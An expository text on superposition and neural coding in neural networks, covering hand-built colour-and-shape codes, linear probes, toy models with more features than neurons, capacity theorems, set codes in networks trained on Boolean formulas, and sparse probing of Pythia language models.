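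Another solution is to give each object its own set of neurons, with eight colour and shape neurons for the object on the left and another eight for the object on the right. A red circle beside a blue square then produces a different pattern from a red square beside a blue circle. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a version that does not need separate neurons. The network multiplies the second object's vector by a fixed matrix before adding it to the first, which moves the second object's features to new directions. "Red on the left" and "red on the right" then have different directions, so a method that searches activations for features would probably list them as two features. This would inflate the list and hide that both mean red. When they wrote, it was an open question whether real networks do this to a large extent.

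They also describe binding by multiplication, an older proposal from cognitive science. The network multiplies every entry of the colour vector by every entry of the shape vector and stores all the products. If red is (1, 0, 0, 0) and a circle is (1, 0, 0, 0), one of the sixteen products is 1 and the rest are 0. The result is Thorpe's local code. Longer vectors give an impractical number of products, so most later proposals compress the products and accept some errors in reading them back.

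### What a single neuron can select

We can also compare the codes by which groups of objects one neuron in the next layer can pick out when only one object is present at a time. The neuron fires if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible groups, counting the empty group and the group of all sixteen.

In the local code, the neuron can select any group of objects. It gives a weight of 1 to every object in the group and 0 to the rest, with a threshold of 0.5. For example, it could fire for red circles and blue squares but not for red squares or blue circles.

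No single neuron can make that selection from the colour-and-shape code. Its totals would have to be above the threshold for red + circle and blue + square, and below it for red + square and blue + circle. But the first two totals add up to the same number as the last two, so these conditions can't all hold. Excluding every group with such a conflict leaves 6,902 groups.

When only one object is present, the six-neuron mixed code allows the same 6,902 selections as the eight-neuron code. Three neurons and an adjustable threshold are enough to give each of the four colours any score, and the same is true of the shapes. To select green, for example, the neuron can fire only when A + B − C is greater than 1.5.

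For the dense code the number falls to 1,882, or about 3% of the groups. Mathematicians call a selection of this kind a threshold function, and OEIS's *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* lists how many there are for a given number of inputs. One neuron can select any one of the sixteen objects, but only 32 of the 120 pairs and 88 of the 1,820 groups of four.

Each colour is a group of four patterns, so if the patterns are assigned at random, a given colour has less than a 5% chance of being selectable. In the assignment above, no colour or shape is selectable. Red fails because the red circle, 0011, and the red square, 1100, together turn on each neuron once, and so do the blue square, 0101, and the blue triangle, 1010. Whatever the weights, the two red totals have the same sum as the two blue totals, so no threshold can separate red from blue.

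A network can still recover red from the dense code in two steps. Four neurons each detect one red object (for the red circle, C + D − A − B must exceed 1.5), and a fifth fires if any of the four does. The first step uses extra neurons to recreate part of the local code.

### A probe for a colour that no neuron represents

Researchers often look for a feature by training a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts whether a chosen property is present. On the local code, a probe for red works perfectly. It gives a weight of 1 to the red-circle, red-square, red-triangle and red-star neurons and 0 to the other twelve. But nothing in the layer represents red itself, because the four neurons are unrelated until the probe's weights group them. Olah concludes that it would be a mistake to say this code has a red feature.

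The dense code leads to the opposite mistake. Its patterns fully determine the colour, but no linear probe can find red, so someone relying on linear probes alone might conclude that the layer has no information about colour.

Testing the probe on a new combination can distinguish the local code from the colour-and-shape code. Suppose researchers train a probe for red on fifteen of the objects, leaving out the red star. In the colour-and-shape code, the probe learns to rely on the red neuron and recognises the red star. In the local code, the red-star neuron is inactive throughout training, so the training data provide no basis for giving it a positive weight, and the probe will normally miss the red star. A cruder check is to train probes for arbitrary groups, such as one made up of the red circle, the green star and the yellow square. On the local code, these probes succeed just as well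 as the probe for red, so the red probe's success is no evidence that the layer encodes red differently from an arbitrary group.

Changing the activations is a stronger test. In the colour-and-shape code, switching off the blue neuron and switching on the red one turns a blue square into a red square. In the local code, adding the probe's direction to the activations for a blue square would switch on the neurons for all four red objects and leave the blue-square neuron on.

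Wattenberg and Viégas list several studies of language models in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for changing it. They suggest this may happen because a model stores the same property in two directions, for instance one for the current word and one for the previous word. A probe for toxic text could do well using only the previous-word direction, while the model relies mainly on the current-word direction when producing the next word.

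## Five features in two neurons: a learned ratio code

Thorpe designed the codes for the coloured shapes by hand. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied which code a network learns when it has more features than neurons. Their model is small enough to work through on paper. In its best-known version, it must pass five features through two neurons, and it learns a ratio code.

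### How the model works

Each input is a list x of five numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise is a random value between 0 and 1. The features don't stand for anything, but the researchers know exactly what they are, which they don't for a language model's features.

The network compresses the list into two activations, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

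h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with five columns. The two numbers in each column give the direction of one feature. If the third feature is active at strength 0.5, the network adds half of the third column to h. To read the feature back, the network uses the transposed table Wᵀ, which multiplies the two activations by the same two numbers and adds the products. The network then adds a bias, a constant learned for each feature, and applies ReLU.

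Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the loss Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over many inputs. The loss multiplies each feature's squared error by the feature's importance Iᵢ and adds up the results.

The network represented more features as they became sparser. When every feature was active in every input, it gave the two most important features directions at right angles and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. If the five features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, the pentagon is regular, with 72 degrees between neighbours.

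### Reading the pentagon

These are the five directions, scaled to length 1 and turned so that feature A lies along the first neuron's axis:

| Feature | Angle | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| B | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| C | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| D | 216° | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| E | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |

Each feature has its own ratio between the two activations. For B, the second activation is about three times the first, whatever B's strength. B and E differ only in the sign of the second activation. Activations can be negative because the hidden layer has no ReLU.

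If all directions have length 1, a fully active feature gives every other feature a reading equal to the cosine of the angle between their directions. This is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features 144 degrees apart. When several features are active, their contributions add up. The last column of the next table shows what remains after adding a bias of −0.309 and applying ReLU.

| Fully active | A | B | C | D | E | Output |
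|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | A = 0.691 |
| A and B | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 | A = 1, B = 1 |
| A and C | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B = 0.309 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

When only A is active, ReLU removes the negative readings and the bias removes the false readings of 0.309 for B and E. The bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.691, but longer weight vectors can make up for this. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, a fully active feature reads 1 and its neighbours read 0. However, a feature at strength 0.5 reads only 0.28, and one below 0.31 reads 0. A smaller bias loses fewer weak features but leaves some interference. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained models used a slight negative bias and rescaled the weights to compensate.

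The code fails when A and C are active together. The decoder reads 0.191 for each of them and 0.618 for B, which is absent, and applying the bias leaves only B. No decoder could fix this, because the two neurons' activations are (0.191, 0.588), exactly what B alone would produce at strength 0.618. The two inputs are indistinguishable from the activations, just as metameric lights are indistinguishable to the eye. When all five features are active together, they cancel out and produce the same activations as an empty input.

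Neighbours such as A and B cause much less error, because they raise each other's readings and the bias brings both back to 1. Of the ten possible pairs, five are neighbours, and the other five, which are 144 degrees apart, produce the serious error.

### Why sparsity decides whether the code works

If each feature is active 5% of the time, 90% of the inputs that contain any feature contain just one. About 9.5% contain two, and half of those pairs are harmless because the two features are neighbours on the pentagon. The pentagon therefore fails badly on only about one non-empty input in twenty. It would be nearly useless if each feature were active half the time, because only 16% of non-empty inputs would contain a single feature and more than half would contain three or more.

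Elhage and colleagues make this argument by splitting the loss into separate terms for inputs with no active features, one, two and so on, each weighted by how often such inputs occur. At high sparsity the one-feature term dominates. Negative interference adds nothing to that term because ReLU removes it, so the best arrangement spreads the feature directions out. This resembles the Thomson problem of finding how electrons that repel one another would settle on a sphere. Without the final ReLU, negative interference also adds to the loss, and representing more features than there are neurons never lowers the loss.

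The best arrangement can change abruptly as sparsity or importance changes. In the simplest case, a network has two features and one neuron. It can represent only the first feature, only the second, or both, with weights of 1 and −1. Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of each option and trained ten networks at each setting. Both methods showed a sharp boundary where one option replaced another, and the researchers call this switch a phase change. In the calculation, the boundary lies where the loss curves of two options cross.

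The pentagon can change in the same way. When the researchers made one of its features rarer, the other four at first moved towards it. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it, and the other four collapsed into two opposite pairs. In a network with 400 features and 30 neurons, the features formed many small groups, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Features in different groups do not interfere when the groups lie at right angles to one another.

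Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. A narrow layer represented some features and dropped the rest, even though nothing distinguished the two groups. As the layer widened, the share of features represented rose smoothly to 100%. Each feature was still either clearly represented or almost absent, so the total can change smoothly even if single features change abruptly.

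The width needed to give every feature a direction grows roughly as k log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k the average number active. With 10,000 features and an average of 50 active, this is about 265, before multiplying by a constant that depends on how much the strengths vary. Adding neurons reduces the loss only slowly until the layer reaches that width, after which the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width. When some features were more frequent than others, the rarest were the last to get a direction.

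### Ratios that depend on the axes

The five-feature model can learn the pentagon in any orientation. The hidden layer has no nonlinearity and therefore no privileged basis, so rotating all five directions together leaves every reading and the loss unchanged. For example, a rotation of 18 degrees moves A from (1, 0), which uses only the first neuron, to (0.951, 0.309), which uses both. The same rotation moves B from (0.309, 0.951) to (0, 1), which uses only the second neuron. Only the angles between features matter, so B's original ratio of 1:3 is arbitrary, and two training runs can learn the same code with entirely different ratios.

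A ReLU on the hidden layer rules out the pentagon. It would turn D's activations from (−0.809, −0.588) into (0, 0) and leave C with only its second activation.

Elhage and colleagues trained models with ten features and five hidden ReLU neurons to see what replaces the pentagon, keeping the best of 1,000 runs for each level of sparsity. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and a feature typically corresponded to a set of neurons. A single model could contain both kinds of neuron. The pressure that produces a ratio code in a linear layer can produce something closer to a set code when each neuron has its own nonlinearity.

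One weakness of this model is that copying the input does not require a hidden ReLU, and the network learns to avoid the ReLU's effect where it can. If the hidden layer has biases, for instance, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. The researchers therefore also trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, a task that does require the ReLU. When the features were sparse enough, they again shared neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for a few others. Anyone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would conclude that it represented the main feature alone.

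### Linear and nonlinear readout

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, worked out how much the capacity of such codes depends on the method of reading them. They illustrate this with two on-off features in one neuron, each active with probability p, independently of the other. The first feature adds 1 to the activation h, and the second subtracts 1.

ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are active. The features then cancel and both outputs are 0, which is an error of 1 for each feature. This happens with probability p², so the expected total error is 2p². A neuron dedicated to the first feature misses the second feature whenever that feature is active, so its expected error is p. Sharing therefore has lower error when p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the shared neuron's error is 0.005 and the dedicated neuron's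 is 0.05. This comparison slightly favors sharing, because the dedicated code could output the second feature's average instead of 0. Its error would then be p(1 − p), and sharing with this ReLU readout would have lower error only when p is below one third.

A purely linear readout does much worse. Its best estimate of the first feature is p + h/2, which is about 0.5 when only that feature is active and about −0.5 when only the other one is. A linear readout accounts for half of each feature's variance however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout accounts for 95% at p = 0.05 and approaches 100% as p falls. As with the dense code for the coloured shapes, a linear probe can score poorly even when the information is present.

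*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of three colours in two neurons to show that even ReLU can miss information that is present. Red, green and blue point in directions 120 degrees apart. If red has strength 1 and green 0.3, their readings are 0.85 and −0.2, so ReLU sets green to zero. But if at most two colours can be present, only one mixture fits the two neurons' activations, so a decoder can solve for both strengths exactly. If all three can be present, the decoder can't always identify the mixture, because a dark red and a medium salmon produce the same activations.

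### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved bounds on the width a linear readout needs. They assumed that at most k of n features are active at once, and required one fixed weighted sum per feature to be nearly correct for every possible combination. A width of about k² log n is enough, and no code can work with much less. A decoder that instead searches for the combination with the smallest total strength needs only about k log(n/k). Doubling k therefore roughly quadruples the width needed for linear readout but only about doubles it for the search. In both cases, for a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width.

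The square comes from requiring the readout to work for every combination of active features. Random directions in a layer of width d typically overlap by about 1/√d. In the worst case, the interference from k active features all has the same sign and adds up to about k/√d, so d has to be larger than k². In a typical input, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel and the total is closer to √(k/d), so d only has to be larger than k. The logarithm is needed because many features must all be read correctly. Vompa (2026) proved in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that a width of about k log n is enough for linear readout to succeed with high probability on a given input.

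Garg and colleagues proved that, for on-off features, adding a bias and ReLU to each weighted sum does not remove the nearly quadratic requirement in the worst case. ReLU never reverses the order of two sums, so if its output separates the inputs that contain a feature from those that do not, a threshold on the original sum separates them too. In the one-neuron example, ReLU gives a much better estimate of a feature's value, but when at most one feature is active, checking whether h is above 0.5 is enough to detect the first feature.

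Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed the toy model's own readout and found a similar gap. For suitable directions, the readout can identify the active features in most random inputs when up to about d/log n features are active, but it can succeed on every input only when up to about √d are active.

They also derived an exact test, for any set of directions, of whether the readout can identify every combination of up to k on-off features. For each feature, the k largest positive overlaps with other features plus the sizes of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps must total less than the squared length of the feature's own direction. The pentagon passes with k = 1, where the total is 0.309, but fails with k = 2, where it is 0.309 + 0.309 + 0.809 = 1.427, whatever biases are chosen.

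Larger layers have more room for feature directions. In one of their examples, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and the overlap between any two directions is either 1/7 or −1/7. Their theorem guarantees that the readout correctly identifies any three active features. In the input they show, the readout also identifies all six active features, because the interference does not reach its worst case.

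### From toy models to large networks

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their results would hold in real networks. They expected superposition to carry over but were much less sure about the geometry. Shi and colleagues describe one piece of supporting evidence, from Liu and colleagues (2025). In a toy model with strong superposition, loss fell in inverse proportion to width (an exponent of 1), and a fit to open-weight language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The agreement is suggestive, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

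Most of this work assumes that features occur independently, but words and topics in real text are strongly correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small models to represent which words occur in passages of internet text. The features formed clusters of related meaning and cyclical structures. Researchers had seen both in language models, but the standard picture of superposition did not explain them. The pentagon's arithmetic suggests why clusters can be useful, since neighbouring features raise each other's readings, which does little harm, and may even help, if they usually occur together. Elhage and colleagues had seen a simpler version of this in their models, which put correlated features at right angles when there was room and side by side when there was not.

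Evenly spread directions are not evidence of learning either. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examines a lower limit on the average squared interference in any linear readout, (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The pentagon reaches this limit exactly, at 3/8, but the random codes tested in the paper came within 0.05% of their own limits. Forty released matrices from trained models, 24 of them sparse-autoencoder dictionaries, exceeded theirs by 0.6% to 20%. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model stayed within 0.7% of the limit, so the extra interference seems to come from what the model learned rather than from fitting an autoencoder.

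The capacity theorems show that suitable directions exist, but not that training a large network finds them or that the network uses its full capacity. Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with d neurons computes only d weighted sums, so it cannot read exponentially many features one by one.

The theorems also assume the directions are known. In the toy model anyone can read them from W, but in a language model researchers have to infer them from activations. Shi and colleagues stress that a method can rebuild the activations accurately without finding the right directions.

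## Boolean networks: reading the neuron sets from the weights

The five-feature model only had to copy its inputs. Most networks also have to combine features into new ones, and overlapping codes make this harder, because a neuron that several features share may respond to the wrong combination. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) studied this problem in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, using small networks trained on Boolean formulas, whose inputs are either true (1) or false (0). They worked out from the weights how each network computed its answer, without recording any activations.

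They call their explanation feature channel coding. A network sends the inputs it must combine to the same set of neurons, called the feature's channel, and each neuron in the set computes the combination. Channels overlap, so the neurons are polysemantic, but each feature has its own set. In this account sets of neurons encode features, whereas the previous section treated superposition as overlapping directions.

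### Computing AND with shared neurons

A single neuron can compute the AND of two inputs as ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. For four inputs the neuron has to subtract 3. If it subtracts less, it computes a soft AND, which also responds, though more weakly, when only some of its inputs are true.

The formulas in these experiments are lists of clauses, such as "x3 and x11". A formula is true if every input in at least one clause is true. The obvious solution is a local code with one AND neuron per clause and an output that adds them up.

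Sharing a neuron between clauses creates false alarms. ReLU(a + b + c + d − 1) outputs 1 for the clause "a and b" and for the clause "c and d", but it also outputs 1 when only a and c are true. No later step can correct this from that neuron alone. The correction also requires neurons that serve only one of the two clauses.

### The network with eight clauses

One of the trained networks has 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and a formula with eight two-variable clauses. For the clause "x3 and x11", both inputs have strong positive connections to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The inputs x3 and x4 do not form a clause, and their sets share only two neurons. Neuron 3 also responds to this pair and has a negative connection to the output.

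The trained weights vary, but a simplified version shows how the output separates the two cases. Suppose every strong connection has a weight of 1 and every neuron subtracts 1 before applying ReLU. Suppose also that the output is the sum of the activations of neurons with positive output weights, minus the sum for neurons with negative output weights.

| True inputs | Neurons that raise the output | Neurons that lower it | Total |
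|---|---|---|---|
| x3 only | none | none | 0 |
| x3 and x11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 | none | 6 |
| x3 and x4 | the two shared neurons | 3 | 1 |

Any threshold between 1 and 6 gives the right answer. Neuron 4 is a poor detector by itself because it serves four clauses. If those clauses share no variables, eight inputs feed it and any two of them make it fire, but only four of the 28 possible pairs are clauses. Its activation still helps, because it and five other neurons each add 1 to the total when x3 and x11 are both true. Without neuron 4 the total would be 5, still well above the total for the false pair.

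The margin shrinks when more inputs are true. Three inputs from three different clauses form three false pairs. If each pair shares two neurons, and no neuron belongs to all three sets, six neurons fire and the total is 6, the same as for a real clause. Neurons with negative output weights become important in this case.

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) reports that, for clauses with four variables, such neurons typically learn a positive weight for one variable and negative weights for the other three. With weights of 1 and −1, the sum is −2 when all four variables are true and 1 when only the positive one is. The neuron therefore responds when that variable is true without its partners, and its response lowers the output.

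The same idea works with two variables. Suppose neuron 3 has positive weights for x3 and x4 and negative weights for their partners. It fires for x3 and x4, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but doesn't fire for x3 and x11, since their weights cancel. It can therefore suppress the false pair, x3 and x4, without weakening the true pair, x3 and x11.

### Recovering the formula

The first layer's weights form a table with one row per neuron and one column per input. Inputs that belong to the same clause use the same neurons, so their columns have large positive weights in the same rows. Adler and colleagues recovered the formula by calculating the correlation between each pair of columns and grouping inputs whose columns were highly correlated.

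In the simplified network, the columns for x3 and x11 are identical, so their correlation is 1. If x4 also uses six neurons and shares two of them with x3, the correlation between their columns is −0.07. This is close to zero because two random sets of six out of 16 neurons share 2.25 on average.

The contrast is weaker when variables belong to several clauses. Suppose a, b and c form the clauses "a and b", "b and c" and "a and c", and each clause has its own three neurons. Every variable then uses six neurons but shares only three with each partner, which lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.2. Two unrelated variables with six random neurons each would share exactly three about 30% of the time, so a correlation of 0.2 is weak evidence of a clause.

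Crowding clauses into few neurons also makes their codes harder to read from the weights. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained eight neurons on eight clauses of four variables each. When they compared the columns, they found clear codes for only four of the clauses. In a network with twice as many neurons but the same number of nonzero weights, all eight were clear. The method therefore works best on networks that have learned their formula well. When it fails to find a clause, the network itself may have a poor code for that clause.

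The columns must also correspond to the features that the network combines. They do in these first experiments, because each input is one variable. Adler and colleagues also trained networks in which an earlier layer mixes the variables, and there the weights can be seriously misleading.

Suppose the earlier layer turns x and y into x + y and x − y. A neuron that adds x and y then needs the weights (1, 0), so it appears to use one input, while a neuron that responds only to x needs (½, ½) and appears to use two. Multiplying each neuron's weights by the earlier layer's mixing matrix recovers its weights on x and y, which are (1, 1) for the first neuron and (1, 0) for the second.

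Bebchuk and Shavit use this multiplication throughout their experiments. The weights of the layer they studied showed no visible structure, but the product showed the clause patterns clearly. The calculation requires the mixing table, which they know in these experiments because they chose the variables. They suggest that for a language model, the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder could replace the table. The quality of the reading would then depend on the quality of the dictionary.

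### How many clauses fit

To find the limits of the code, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on formulas with 2 to 64 clauses of four variables each. Up to eight clauses can have entirely separate variables, but with 64 clauses the average variable belongs to eight of them. A network with a given number of neurons can reliably compute only a limited number of clauses. Errors begin when the codes overlap too much to be told apart, and they increase as more clauses are added.

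Overlap limits the number of usable sets. Sixteen neurons have 8,008 different sets of six, but if no two sets may share more than two neurons, at most 16 can be in use, the same number as in a local code. Allowing three shared neurons raises the maximum to 112 but weakens the contrast, because a false pair in the simplified network could then activate three neurons, compared with six for a true pair.

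Counting also shows that signs alone can't describe the most crowded of these networks. With 32 inputs there are 35,960 possible clauses of four variables, and so more than 2⁶⁷² formulas with 64 clauses. The first layer of a 16-neuron network has 16 × 32 = 512 weights, which allow only 2⁵¹² patterns of signs, far too few to give each formula its own. The sizes of the weights would have to carry some of the information, if only by distinguishing weights near zero from large ones.

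Kong and colleagues tested whether crowding itself causes the errors. Their network with eight neurons and eight clauses classified 78.7% of test inputs correctly. They split each neuron in two and divided its incoming weights between the halves, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. When each clause's inputs stayed together, accuracy rose to 99.4% after further training. Dividing the inputs at random also raised accuracy, to 88.7%.

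The paper explains the random case by comparing two probabilities. Two four-variable clauses collide in one of the new neurons only if all eight inputs fall in the same half, which has probability 2 × (½)⁸, or 1 in 128. A single clause stays whole with probability 2 × (½)⁴, or 1 in 8. Splitting therefore removes collisions much faster than it breaks up useful codes, and a clause that uses several neurons has several chances to stay whole in at least one of them. With eight original neurons, the benefit levelled off beyond about 16 clauses, where even the split network was crowded.

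### Theoretical limits on computing

Adler and Shavit had already derived general limits for this kind of computation in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). They considered an architecture whose parameters can be set to compute any ordered list of c pairwise ANDs. Both the inputs and the outputs use overlapping codes.

The lower limit comes from counting the possible tasks. A fixed set of c pairs can appear in c! orders. Each order is a different task and needs different parameters, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(c!) bits. For a million ANDs this is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million weights of eight bits each. A square table of that size connects about 1,520 neurons to another 1,520. Adler and Shavit extended the argument to networks that make errors on some inputs.

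In general, the number of parameters needed to compute c features must grow at least as fast as c log c. With a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(c log c), so a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. If few features are active at once, the layer can represent exponentially many, which is far more than it can compute.

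Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit. It computes c ANDs without error using on the order of √c log c neurons when only a small, fixed number of inputs are active at once. If v inputs can be active, the number of neurons rises by a factor that includes v × 2ᵛ, which is 8 for two inputs and 10,240 for ten.

For inputs that take part in only a few ANDs, the design assigns each AND output a set of neurons and sends both of that output's inputs to the set. The sets for different outputs overlap. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found the same arrangement in networks that had learned it through ordinary training.

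The limits apply to architectures that must handle every task in the family. Shi and colleagues point out in their survey that a network built for one particular task may need fewer resources. They describe a design by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that makes every pairwise AND of its inputs available at once, using fewer neurons than the lower limit seems to allow. The design's list of ANDs is fixed, so it does not contradict the limit.

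Hänni and colleagues' design connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs. A later step averages the neurons connected to both of two inputs to find out whether both are true. Because the subsets are random, many untrained networks contain something similar, and with enough neurons, pairwise ANDs can be read from them too. A successful probe for "x3 and x4" would therefore not show that the network had learned or used this combination. In the clause network, the output weights help determine whether it did, because they show which sets of neurons raise the final answer.

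### Why the sets overlap when there is room

The network with eight clauses had 16 neurons, so it could have computed each clause with a separate neuron. No combination of true inputs would then have caused one clause to be mistaken for another. Training nevertheless produced a network in which one clause used six neurons and one neuron helped compute four clauses.

It is not yet known why training produces several detectors for each clause. The most developed hypothesis concerns the random weights at the start of training. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, a quarter of the neurons, on average, have positive weights for both inputs in a given clause. In a layer of 16 neurons, that is four neurons per clause, about two of which also have positive output weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, strengthens whatever already reduces the error, so it can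 improve several weak detectors together without selecting one neuron for each clause.

Earlier work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), summarised by Shi and colleagues, showed that polysemantic neurons can form even in simple models with enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights can favour the same neuron for several features, and some forms of training preserve this arrangement. Polysemantic neurons therefore don't prove that a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

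Bebchuk and Shavit followed the process in networks trained on four-variable clauses, counting how many of a clause's four signs were wrong in each neuron at the start. With random signs, on average one neuron in 16 has four positive weights for a given clause, and four in 16 have exactly one wrong sign. Many of these near-codes became complete during training. Others disappeared, especially in neurons that already served several clauses, which suggests that the outcome depends on both the initial signs and interference between clauses.

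They also kept only the largest quarter of the first layer's weights and reset those to their starting values. In one run, the full trained network was 97.8% accurate. The reduced network reached 85.6% before any retraining, because removing weights had itself created many complete clause patterns. Retraining raised its accuracy to 96.3%, with a substantially different assignment of clauses to neurons. For example, one clause moved from a neuron that would have served four clauses to one that served fewer. The formula therefore doesn't determine the sets, so someone who reads them from one network can't expect to find the same neurons in another.

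These experiments support the hypothesis for small networks and show that starting weights influence which neurons a clause uses. They do not rule out other causes, such as an advantage to having several neurons contribute to the same answer.

### Sets without Boolean inputs

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who were not part of the group that developed feature channel coding, ran a test with continuous values in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They trained 50 neurons to compute ReLU separately for each of 100 inputs. Each input was zero 98% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1.

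An earlier version of this task seemed to show that 50 neurons could compute 100 functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced this apparent success to a connection that bypassed the neurons and mixed the inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed that connection. When they trained the network to minimise squared errors, it learned 50 functions perfectly and the others not at all.

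Training on the fourth power of the errors produced a shared code. The fourth power gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. Four errors of 0.5 add as much to the loss as one error of 1 when squared, but only a quarter as much when raised to the fourth power. Ignoring half the inputs therefore gives a higher loss than making small errors on all of them. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried had the same effect.

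In the resulting network, each input had large positive weights to between five and seven neurons, and each neuron had large positive weights from 10 to 12 inputs. The large weights averaged 0.34, and the rest averaged −0.02. To test whether these sets of neurons identify the inputs, the researchers placed the activations caused by one input on the neurons belonging to another. For every pair of inputs with sets of the same size, the strongest output was the second input's.

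The exact sizes of the weights mattered much less. Replacing all the large weights with one value and all the small ones with another, and calculating the output weights from these two values with a single scaling factor, raised the loss by only 13%. A hand-designed set code did about as well when its sets overlapped as little as possible. Otherwise, its loss was 1.7 to 1.9 times that of the trained network.

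Neurons that served more inputs had smaller weights, which compensates for crowding and explains part of the remaining variation. The researchers could not explain all of it. The network also made every active output too small, which reduced the false signals on the inactive ones. The set identifies which input is active, but its strength still depends on graded activations.

### A clause that the weights contain but the network does not report

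Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, describe a case where small changes in value matter a lot. They trained networks on several clauses, then applied methods meant to make a network forget one of them. They tuned each method so that the network no longer recognised that clause but still recognised the others.

One method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training on examples of the target clause. Afterwards, the network's output no longer signalled the clause, but the weights for that clause pointed in almost the same direction as before. Their average cosine distance from the originals, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles, was 0.000 for neurons that raise the output and 0.002 for those that lower it.

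Further training showed that this remnant was usable. When the researchers trained the networks on only the other clauses, 46% recovered the forgotten one, meaning they again recognised at least 80% of its examples. A second method, which subtracts a weight change associated with the clause, left a similarly intact pattern, and 83% of those networks recovered the clause. In the third method, new networks learned from the old ones' answers without seeing the clause. Their weights for the clause were nearly at right angles to the originals, and none recovered it from training on the other clauses.

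Reading the weights revealed stored information that testing the network's behaviour would have missed. But someone who looked only at the pattern of signs would have wrongly concluded that the network still recognised the clause. Predicting the network's answer also requires the sizes of the weights and biases, because a small shift can move a neuron's total input across its threshold.

### From formulas to images

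Most of the evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer and a formula the researchers already knew. Adler and colleagues also examined other kinds of Boolean formula, networks with several outputs and a simple one-dimensional vision task. Much of the later work shares at least one author with the original paper. Bebchuk and Shavit compare their results to a now widely used cancer therapy when it had cured only mice, and they leave open whether their ideas extend to larger models.

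Kong and colleagues also split neurons in networks that classify images, the most realistic task they tried. Accuracy improved again, especially when the original network had few neurons. They chose which inputs to keep together by similarities in the weights, as they had when grouping variables into clauses, but for images these groups did no better than random ones. The improvement is consistent with less interference, but it gives no evidence that the groups were the features the network used. The researchers also had no list of correct groups for images, whereas they could check the groups for a formula against its clauses.

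## Phrases and scripts in language models: finding the combinations

Adler and colleagues could check the sets of neurons they read from a Boolean network's weights against a formula they had chosen, but a language model comes with no such formula. In 2023, two groups published ways of finding combinations of neurons from a language model's activations, and later research builds on both. One group started from properties it could name, such as the phrase "social security", and searched for the neurons that indicate them. The other started from the activations alone and trained a second network to produce candidate properties.

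### Probes limited to a few neurons

An ordinary linear probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success reveals little about which neurons matter. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore limited each probe to k neurons and gave all the others a weight of zero. If a probe with k = 1 works, a single neuron is enough to indicate the property. If it fails but a probe with k = 3 works, a combination of neurons is needed to read the property.

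The study covered seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. The probes read the activations of MLP neurons, which in these models use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. The study tested more than 100 properties, including the language of a passage, the tense of a verb and the occupation of a named person.

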